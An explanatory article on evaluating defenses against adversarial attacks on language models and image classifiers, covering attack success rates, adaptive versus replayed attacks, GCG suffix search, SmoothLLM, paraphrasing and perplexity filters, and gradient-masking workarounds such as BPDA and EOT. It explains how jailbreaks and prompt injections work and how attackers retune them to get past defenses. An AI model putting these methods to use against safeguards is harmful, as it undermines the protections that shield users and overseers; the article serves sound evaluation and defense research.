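# Telling real safety mechanisms from distribution-shift artifacts in evaluations of AI defenses

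## Why a lower attack success rate has two possible explanations

In AI security research, a defense is anything a developer adds to a model or the system around it to make attacks fail, such as a prompt, a filter, further training, a reasoning step or a permission rule. Researchers usually test a defense by comparing how often attacks succeed with and without it. If the success rate drops from 90% to almost zero, the system may have begun to recognize and stop harmful requests. Or the defense may only have changed the inputs or the model so that attacks tailored to the old system fail, in which case an attacker could succeed again by adapting them. The usual test can't distinguish these explanations because both can produce the same result. Researchers have been looking for experiments that can since the 2010s, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

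### Attacks, access and defenses

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone designs to force a machine learning system into an error. The standard kind is a photograph of a cat, with pixel changes too slight to notice, that an image classifier (a program that assigns pictures to categories) labels a dog. The attacker normally has to stay within a budget, such as a limit on how much any pixel may change.

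Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained never to reveal how a film ends might do so when a user asks it to play a cinema usher describing the last scene to a friend. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party, who plants instructions in material the model reads to turn it against its user's task. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) built a harmless version in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, where a model had to answer a factual question from a web page that also contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that such attacks are possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

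People write many of these attacks by hand and find others by computer search. One kind found by search is the adversarial suffix, an optimized string, often gibberish, that the attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard algorithm runs for 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The algorithm therefore uses 256,000 queries to fit one short string to one model.

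Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which determine what information an attacker can use to search for a successful input. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which to change an input to bring the attack closer to success. An attacker who receives only output scores, such as the probability of each possible next word, can still see whether a change helped. An attacker who receives only the outputs sees a refusal or an answer and has to guess what to try next. Researchers call the first level white-box and the other two black-box.

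Defenses fall into several families. A developer can add a prompt that tells the model which instructions to trust, or train the model further to refuse known attacks. A guard model, a separate classifier, screens inputs or outputs and blocks what it flags. Input transformations paraphrase a text or compress an image before the model receives it. Some detectors rely on a secret, such as a hidden code word that the model should repeat but won't if an injected instruction has taken over. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, where they can consider whether a request is acceptable. Permission rules limit the model's actions from outside it. For example, they can prevent an email assistant from sending a message until the user clicks to approve it.

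Nobody can calculate in advance how secure most AI defenses are. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review four common approaches for language models (training on known attacks, training against disturbances inside the model, external classifiers and random changes to the input) and conclude that none yields a system whose security anyone can analyze formally. The evidence has to come from attacking the defended systems and counting how many attacks succeed.

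### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests on which the attacker gets what they wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how widely these two rates can differ. Jailbreak studies mostly measure the share of requests, counting a request as a success if any try gets an answer. Some studies allow many tries per request, while others allow one. If a single try at a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of one attack's best-of-392 rate with another's single-try rate.

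Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, 160 requests from an earlier benchmark without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The benchmark's published rate for a single reply was 31%, although success was judged somewhat differently.

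Judging is its own source of error. For language models the judge is usually another model. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, the rate that researchers should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates average 60% and 46%. A defense that changes the length or style of a model's replies could therefore lower the measured rate without stopping a single attack. Rando and colleagues point to a nastier version: a defense whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through whatever the judge misses.

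Comparing two attack success rates requires counting successes the same way and using a judge that errs equally on both systems. The rest of this section assumes both conditions hold.

### Reported gain, surviving gain and artifact

A genuine check is a step whose outcome depends on whether the request is harmful or the instruction is authorized, and that outcome changes what the system does. A distribution-shift artifact is a drop in attack success that occurs because the defense moved the inputs or the model away from what the attack was tuned for, and that disappears once the attacker retunes. For example, suppose an attacker uses 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens that work in one exact context. If a developer then adds a paragraph of instructions in front of them, the tokens may well stop working, even if the paragraph has nothing to do with safety.

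Some notation makes the question exact. Let M be the model, D the defense, M+D the defended system and A(X) the attacks that someone has tuned on system X. ASR(X, A(Y)) is then the success rate on system X of attacks tuned on system Y. Chouldechova and colleagues draw the same distinction in their own formalism, where an attack method takes as one of its ingredients the system on which the attacker builds the attack, and that system may or may not be the target. Three quantities follow:

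- Reported gain = ASR(M, A(M)) − ASR(M+D, A(M))
- Surviving gain = ASR(M, A(M)) − ASR(M+D, A(M+D))
- Artifact = reported gain − surviving gain = ASR(M+D, A(M+D)) − ASR(M+D, A(M))

When researchers replay A(M) against M+D, they are using a fixed attack, written or optimized before the defense existed or without regard to it. A(M+D) is an adaptive attack, designed against the defended system by someone who knew how the defense works.

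Suppose attacks tuned on the undefended model succeed on 90% of harmful requests, but only 2% when replayed against the defended system. When the attacks are retuned against that system, they succeed on 85%. The reported gain is 88 points, but only 5 of those remain after retuning, and the other 83 are an artifact of distribution shift. Both explanations hold in this example. A guard model might recognize harmful requests in plain wording, which is a genuine check, and also block old gibberish suffixes merely because they look unusual.

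The undefended model's attack success rate cancels out of the artifact (85 − 2 = 83), so researchers can measure the artifact on the defended system alone. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports accuracy under attack for an AI agent working on web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know the defense, the agent's accuracy on 60 pages was 40.0% with compressed images and 39.6% with added random noise. When the researchers retuned the attack to each defense, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, so the artifact was 31.7 points for compression and 27.5 for noise.

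Retuning itself may account for a little less of the change, because the retuned score takes the worst result over two new perturbations and the old one, which gave the retuned attacker more tries. A strict comparison would give both attackers the same number of tries. The sample of 60 pages is also small, so the ranges for compression are wide, from 28% to 52% before retuning and from 2% to 17% after. They do not overlap, however, so there is little doubt about the direction of the result.

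### The attacker knows the design

In A(M+D), evaluators assume that the attacker knows how D works, although a developer might object that real attackers often don't. This assumption follows a principle from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). One was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key stays secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Security can fail wherever it depends on a secret, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

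Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and specify which secrets a defense may keep. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for every input meets these conditions, provided that the attacker knows its distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtraction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any convincing test to let the attacker at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send queries. This minimum doesn't include access to the weights, so an attacker can know exactly how a defense works and still have only the system's replies to work from.

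Giving attackers full access also measures a defense's robustness most accurately because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). A system that withstands attackers with full knowledge of it will withstand those who know less, but withstanding uninformed attackers tells us little about how it would fare against informed ones. An informed attacker may not even need to optimize the attack. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), an attacker who had simply read the specification got past a layered defense for systems that look up documents before they answer, without any optimization.

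### Every measured rate is a floor

Write ASR*(X) for the highest success rate that any attacker could reach on system X within the stated limits on access and budget. An evaluator never observes this number. What the evaluator observes is how well some particular attack did, and so

ASR(X, A(X)) ≤ ASR*(X).

Carlini and colleagues argue that, for a defender, an attack gives an upper bound on robustness. They call robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can establish. Random testing is especially weak. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

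In the invented example, 85% is a lower bound on the success rate attackers can achieve against the defended system. A better attack could raise it to 90% and eliminate the remaining 5-point gain. The undefended model's 90% is also a lower bound, so the true gain, ASR*(M) − ASR*(M+D), could instead be larger than 5 points. But attackers have usually had far more practice on ordinary models than on a new defense, so the defended figure is more likely to be too low.

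How far the measured attack success rate (ASR) falls below the rate the best possible attack would achieve depends on how good the available attacks are. Attacks on image classifiers are good because pixel values vary continuously, the attacker's goal can be written as a formula, and following the gradient usually leads to an error. Even there, a defense can cause gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless for guiding the search while successful attacks still exist. Attacks on language models are harder to find because text comes in discrete pieces and "harmful" has no formula. Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A low ASR for a language model may therefore mean only that the search was poor. When Nasr and colleagues put more effort into attacking twelve published defenses, they got past most of them more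 than 90% of the time. They write that the most an evaluation by attack can do for a defense is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Harmless requests, and attackers who do not adapt

Suppose a defense makes the model refuse everything. The attack success rate falls to zero and stays there however long anyone retunes the attack. By the accounting above, all 90 points survive and none are an artifact, even though the system checks nothing and is useless.

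Surviving retuned attacks is not enough to show that a defense is a genuine check, because a genuine check must treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Researchers also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses. Carlini and colleagues ask for the equivalent with image classifiers: accuracy on ordinary images and, where a defense can reject an input, a curve that shows how much ordinary accuracy is lost at each rejection threshold. Researchers can also use a sham control, which changes the input or the model as much as the defense does but leaves out its safety content. If a paragraph about gardening lowers the attack success rate as much as a paragraph about safety, the safety content did not cause the drop.

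An artifact can still have some practical value, because many attackers copy an old attack and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. NIST notes that testing can close off enough routes to make attacks harder than would-be attackers are able or willing to manage. *Obfuscated Gradients*, however, argues that a defense that takes an attacker ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

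Much of this disagreement comes from people wanting to know different things. If a share q of attackers adapts and the rest replay old attacks, the overall success rate in the invented example is 2% × (1 − q) + 85% × q. If q is 10%, the overall rate is 10.3%, a large improvement on 90% for whoever runs the system. But q does not stay fixed. One person who works out a retuned attack can publish it, and everyone who copies it then succeeds 85% of the time without having adapted anything.

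## Tests with fixed and transferred attacks

Most evaluators of language-model defenses take a published set of jailbreaks, or optimize adversarial suffixes on another model that is convenient to attack, then send everything to the defended system and count the successes. If the suffixes come from a different model M′, the count gives ASR(M+D, A(M′)), and an attack can fail because of either the defense or the change of model.

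An attack transferred to a different model can have a very low success rate even if that model has no defense. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested suffixes optimized on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, on five models. The suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna, 96% on Guanaco and 70% on Falcon, but only 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM, which nobody had defended. If ChatGLM's developers had added a safety prompt before this test, they could easily have credited the prompt with the 4% rate.

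Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, had the same problem when building a test set for a defense that asks a model to repeat its answer and treats a refusal as a sign of harm. A published suffix attack on 520 harmful requests produced only 60 jailbreaks without any defense, so even a perfect defense would have lowered the attack's success rate by less than 12 percentage points. They had to add a second kind of attack to get enough jailbreaks to test on.

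Measuring the undefended rate on the same model first solves this problem, but a fall from 98% to zero can still be an artifact because of how attackers make suffixes.

### How attackers fit a suffix to one model

The attacker takes a harmful request and the first few words of a compliant reply, then searches for a suffix to the request that makes the model likely to begin its reply with those words. Language models write one token at a time, so a model that has begun a compliant reply tends to continue it. Zhang and colleagues call this the "auto-regressive trap".

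The search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary string of about 20 tokens. At each step, the attacker calculates a gradient for every position in the string to estimate which token swaps would make the compliant opening more likely. The estimate is rough because gradients describe small continuous changes, while token swaps are discrete. The attacker therefore tests a random batch of promising swaps on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats the process several hundred times. GCG accounts for the 256,000 queries per suffix mentioned above.

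Each of those choices depends on the model's weights, how its tokenizer splits text and the words around the suffix. Unless the attacker optimizes on several models at once, nothing in the procedure favors a suffix that works elsewhere, and the result is often brittle. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in suffixes that worked on Vicuna and Llama 2. With 10% of the characters changed, the attack success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change. A defense can therefore score nearly perfectly against these suffixes by disturbing the input about as much as a few random typing errors would, even though such errors have nothing to do with safety.

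### What predicts whether a suffix works elsewhere

Some suffixes work on requests and models the attacker never optimized for, and researchers have recently begun to work out which ones. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied four small open models and 100 harmful requests. For each model and request, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starts, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, or 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

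Their main predictor comes from inside the model. As a model reads a prompt it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The average activations for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones give a "refusal direction" v. Earlier research had found that adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a is the activation for the plain request and a′ the activation for the request with a suffix, then

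suffix push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩,

which is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing.

Taken alone, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with 3.6 to 35 times the odds of success, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds by at most 1.9, and similarity explained under 5% of the variation in success. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction also predicted success, but when the researchers analyzed the predictors together, its effect was smaller and was positive for some models and negative for others.

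Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked better on the easier Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama that no predictor reached statistical significance. This is a problem for evaluators tempted to make suffixes on an easier model and try them on the model they want to test, because those suffixes mostly fail with or without a defense.

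Ball and colleagues also tried to use their findings to make better attacks. On undefended Llama 3.2, ordinary suffixes succeeded in 552 of 40,000 pairs (1.4%). When the search also aimed for a larger push, the best setting succeeded in 855 (2.1%). The push is therefore probably part of what causes attacks to succeed, although the gain was small, at less than one percentage point, and most of the evidence is correlational.

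If that account is roughly right, anything that changes a model's activations can stop a transferred suffix. More safety training might do this by making refusal more robust, but a new prompt template might also do it by accident, and counting failed suffixes doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Random changes and a majority vote

Robey and colleagues turned the brittleness of suffixes into a defense, which they called SmoothLLM. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, in which an image classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label wins. SmoothLLM does much the same with text:

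1. Make N copies of the prompt, and in each copy change a random q% of the characters. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defense has no information about where a suffix might be.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each reply as jailbroken or not, and take the majority.
4. Return one of the replies on the majority side.

In the last step, the judge only counts votes. If most of the copies get a harmful answer, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer by design.

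Against GCG suffixes it did extremely well. The undefended success rates were 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2, and with more than six copies and random character swaps both fell below 1%. To see what such a figure depends on, let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that more than half of the copies fail is

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2.

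SmoothLLM is slightly more generous than this, because it counts a tie as a successful defense. With ten copies the numbers are:

| α (chance that one altered copy breaks the attack) | More than half of 10 copies break it | At least half do (SmoothLLM's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 3.3% |

The model and the defense are identical in all three rows, and only the attack differs. The 0.8 measures how brittle the attacker's text is, not whether the model can recognize a harmful request. An attacker who finds a sturdier wording, with α at 0.2, gets through at least 96.7% of the time. Voting weakens the defense against that attacker, since a single altered copy would have held 20% of the time and ten copies hold at most 3.3% of the time.

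SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption about α. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. Given k, the probability α can be calculated by counting. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defense changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, about 99% of copies break the attack and the vote almost never goes wrong. But the attacker chooses the suffix and therefore k. The theorem covers k-unstable suffixes but doesn't show that an attacker has to use one.

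In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption and found that it "rarely holds in practice", even for ordinary attacks. As they changed more characters, the success rate fell gradually and never reached zero. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 still gives about 10% after ten changes and levels off at 4.3%. They propose a softer condition, under which an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. This is more realistic, but they too assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and the guarantee covers only known attacks because ε has to be measured on them.

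The best evidence about what SmoothLLM does comes from the original paper's tests against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the harmful request in fluent prose, over several rounds, until the target complies. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success on Vicuna roughly 100-fold, but it only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. It cut PAIR's success 29-fold on GPT-3.5, so fluent text does not always get past it. Both attacks ask for harmful material, so a check for harm should have caught many of the fluent requests too, and the weaker results against PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4 are consistent with a defense that works mostly by breaking brittle strings.

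Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which they call the gold standard. SmoothLLM's random character changes leave no gradient to follow, so the team optimized suffixes against a differentiable stand-in and then used them against SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This is some evidence for the defense, but the attack was again a transferred one, and it could have failed because the stand-in was a poor copy of the real system.

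SmoothLLM also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges wrongly counted this as a jailbreak, which inflated the attack's measured success. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposed altering the copies in ways that preserve their meaning. Plain SmoothLLM is still used as a benchmark, though. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), for example, tests its attack against a version with six copies and 10% of characters swapped.

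### Paraphrasing, retokenization and perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues tested three other simple defenses. Their tables also show how often each model complied with the harmful request without a suffix, a comparison that many later studies lack.

Paraphrasing, where another language model rewrites the prompt before the target reads it, mostly returned each model to the compliance rate it had without the attack. The rewriting usually drops the gibberish suffix. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, which also complied with 5% of plain harmful requests, and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, which complied with 31% of plain requests. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and still complied with 88% after paraphrasing. The paraphraser did add a little checking of its own, since it sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, which probably explains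 Alpaca's small drop. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10%.

An attacker can try to get around a paraphraser in two ways. One is to optimize a string that makes the paraphraser write out the adversarial text. With full access to a paraphraser, Jain and colleagues got it to reproduce all ten tokens of one such text. The other is to write an attack that works through its meaning, which a good paraphrase should preserve. However, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) reports that paraphrasing generally lowered the success of its fluent attack too, by amounts that varied from model to model.

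Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". When 40% of the tokenizer's usual merges were dropped at random, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. A fluent attack doesn't depend on a special combination of tokens, so there is little reason to expect retokenization to stop it.

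A perplexity filter blocks improbable text. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ),

where a language model supplies the probabilities. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among a set of plain harmful requests, and the filter then caught practically every GCG suffix. By construction it also let through every one of those harmful requests. It would be hard to find a clearer case of a defense with a near-perfect score whose outcome does not depend on harm.

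The filter responds to unusual text, whoever writes it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends perplexity filters for their low rate of false alarms, but Jain and colleagues found that theirs blocked 6% of harmless instructions on average, or 9% when it scored the text in ten-token windows. They thought this was too many for a filter used alone.

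Attackers can try to evade such a filter with fluent prompts. In the 2024 paper on out-of-distribution settings, the perplexity of the attack prompts overlapped with that of ordinary questions, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. *MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that plants false entries in the long-term memory of AI agents. Strict filters suppressed some cruder attacks but were less effective against the paper's more natural-looking entries unless they also made the agent noticeably less useful.

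In 2023, retuning a suffix to be both effective and probable was much harder. When Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to the search's goals, the attack quickly became no better than a plain request. Shorter suffixes helped somewhat. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. The researchers attributed the difficulty to the weak search methods then available and wrote that this might or might not change rapidly.

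### When random changes help the attacker

Retokenization can weaken refusals as well as attacks. With no suffix present, it raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models that have learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual form are worse at refusing them when the tokens are unfamiliar.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, deliberately measured this second effect. They made 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful requests, tested them on 17 models, and counted how many requests had enough copies answered to rule out most judging errors. For deleted characters, the model had to comply with at least two of the 25 copies. The alterations typically changed only 5% of the characters and used no search or feedback from the model.

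For models with safety training, the most effective alterations raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points. Deleting random characters raised it from 24% to 40% for Llama 3 8B and from 35% to 44% for GPT-4o. Changes scattered through the request worked better than a block of random characters added to one end, perhaps because scattered changes disturb the tokens of the request itself.

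Much of this gain comes from having 25 tries. In the main experiment the model always chose its most probable next token, so the unaltered request got the same reply every time and effectively had one try. When Vega and colleagues let the model's wording vary and sent the unaltered request 25 times too, Llama 3 8B complied with 39% of requests, almost as many as it had with the deletions. Deleting characters as well still added 8 points, but the six kinds of alteration taken together did about 3 points worse than no alteration. For several models the advantage disappeared.

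This is modest evidence that typing errors are a good attack, and better evidence that defenses built on random changes need a majority vote. Suppose a model complies with 10% of the altered copies of a request it would normally refuse. An attacker who sees 25 replies gets at least one harmful answer 93% of the time. SmoothLLM returns only one reply, taken from the majority, and the chance that more than half of ten copies comply is about 1 in 7,000. A defense that alters the prompt once and returns the reply would, in this example, create a 10% risk of a harmful answer where there was none. A test that used only old suffixes would miss this risk, because the suffixes would stop working and the defense would appear to have no downside.

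### What replayed attacks are good for

A high success rate in a replay test is enough to show that a defense fails, because every success is a real harmful answer from the defended system, even if the attack is old or came from another model. A developer who sees an 88% success rate against Alpaca behind a paraphraser doesn't need to try a stronger attack.

A low attack success rate is little evidence of a real safety mechanism. The attack may never have worked on that model, the defense may have disrupted a brittle attack string, or the system may actually be checking for harm.

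Fixed attack sets are still useful. Making one GCG suffix can take hours on several processors, while replaying it takes one query. Two laboratories can send the same text to two systems, and a developer can rerun the set after every update to check whether an old vulnerability has returned. Many real attackers will also use known attacks. Jain and colleagues propose limiting how much compute an attacker of a language model may use. They reason that limiting an attack's visibility makes little sense when no human checks the inputs, and that existing attacks already need a great deal of compute, so a defense that greatly increases this amount is worth having. That seems right for a company deciding what to install this month, as long as nobody treats a low attack success rate as a measure of how well the system recognizes harm.

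The choice of attacks matters more than their number. Ten thousand suffixes from one algorithm tend to share a weakness, and a defense that happens to exploit that weakness will stop nearly all of them. A smaller set that includes gibberish, fluent rewriting, and the plain requests can at least show when this has happened. We learn more about SmoothLLM from the PAIR attacks that got past it than from all the suffixes that failed.

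## Retuned attacks on image-classifier defenses

Researchers defending image classifiers encountered the problem with replayed attacks years before anyone optimized a suffix against a chatbot. Three times between 2017 and 2020, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took a batch of recently published defenses, rewrote the attack for each one, and measured how much protection was left.

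Most of this research reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher numbers are better for the defender. The attacker can typically change each color value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit that appears in papers as 8/255 or 0.031. Within that limit, an attacker can reduce a standard classifier's robust accuracy to about zero. The images mostly come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) or ImageNet (photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

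The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from an image with true label y, or from a random point near it, and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵢ), y))),

where f is the classifier, L measures how wrong its answer is, α is the step size and Proj pulls the image back inside the budget. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the answer more wrong. Everything depends on the gradient ∇L, so PGD fails against a defense that masks it.

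### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers. They tested each method against an attacker who did not know about the detector and one who knew everything about it. Where it was informative, they added an attacker who knew the detector's design but not its trained weights.

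Even before any retuning, six of the ten defenses did significantly worse than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple algorithms. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

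"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" retuned its attack by changing what the attack optimizes. For several detectors, the paper treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class alongside the ten real ones, then searched for an image that the combined system would put in a wrong but real class. One detector caught 98% of MNIST attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The retuned attack evaded it every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Attackers who knew the design could evade all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images.

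One of the ten defenses is a clear example of a distribution-shift artifact. Its designers had noticed that adversarial MNIST digits differ statistically from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the pixels at the image border. These are almost always exactly zero in natural digits, and typical attacks raise them slightly above zero. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

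Retuning can also fail on the first try. One detector measures how much a classifier's answers vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. It still caught the eleventh-class attack 60% of the time. The attack often failed because its objective was badly scaled, which gradient descent handled poorly. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack.

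### Three kinds of gradient masking and two repairs

As designers began testing against iterative attacks such as PGD, some new defenses did very well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute many of these successes to gradient masking, which they divide into three forms.

A defense shatters gradients when part of it has no usable slope, either because that part jumps between values or because it is numerically unstable. For example, suppose a defense g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier f gives a one-pixel image the score f(z) = z − 0.55, where a positive score means "cat". If the pixel is x = 0.62, g rounds it to 0.6, so the score is 0.05. If the attacker nudges x to 0.621, g still rounds it to 0.6 and the score does not change. The gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel.

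The repair is to run the defense normally but replace g with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If g returns something close to its input, the approximation can be the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x̂).

In the example, f has a slope of 1 at 0.6, so the attacker should lower x. Four steps of 0.02 lower the pixel by 0.08, to 0.54. The defense rounds this to 0.5, the score becomes −0.05, and the classifier no longer labels the image a cat. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They stress that the forward pass must use the real g, because using the approximation in both directions worked much worse or not at all.

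Random gradients come from defenses that alter the image or the network differently each time. The gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Say four draws give slopes of 3, −2, 4 and −1 for some pixel. An attacker who uses one draw at a time moves the pixel the wrong way half the time, while the average, 1, gives the right direction. This works because, for random transformations t,

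∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

which means that the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score. Researchers call it expectation over transformation (EOT). In practice the attacker averages perhaps 10 to 40 draws at every step.

Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defenses that process an image in a long loop. The gradient through 100 repetitions is a product of 100 factors. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. An attacker can bypass the loop with BPDA, or write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and search over z.

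### Nine defenses in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues used these repairs to attack defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. They tested the nine that were said to withstand fully informed attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely. The seventh rebuilds handwritten digits with a generative model, and the practical attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The attacks did not disprove the claims made for the other two, adversarial training and a variant of it.

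One defense randomly resizes and pads each photograph. Its designers had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged gradients over such choices reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Evaluation habits then improved. Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in 2019, including a checklist of common mistakes. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defense papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defenses from leading conferences. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation, but the re-evaluation substantially weakened all thirteen defenses using existing techniques.

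| Defense | Re-evaluated | Main change to the attack | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each color value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | 2018 | Smooth approximation of the encoding | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images toward more probable ones) | 2018 | Approximation in place of a long loop | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 2020 | Slope averaged over 20,000 nearby points | 13.1% | 0% |
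| Error-correcting codes (many networks combined) | 2020 | Removal of a numerically unstable last step | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net (drops pixels at random, then reconstructs them) | 2020 | Gradients averaged over 40 random masks | 35% | 15% |

All five rows are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, without adversarial training.

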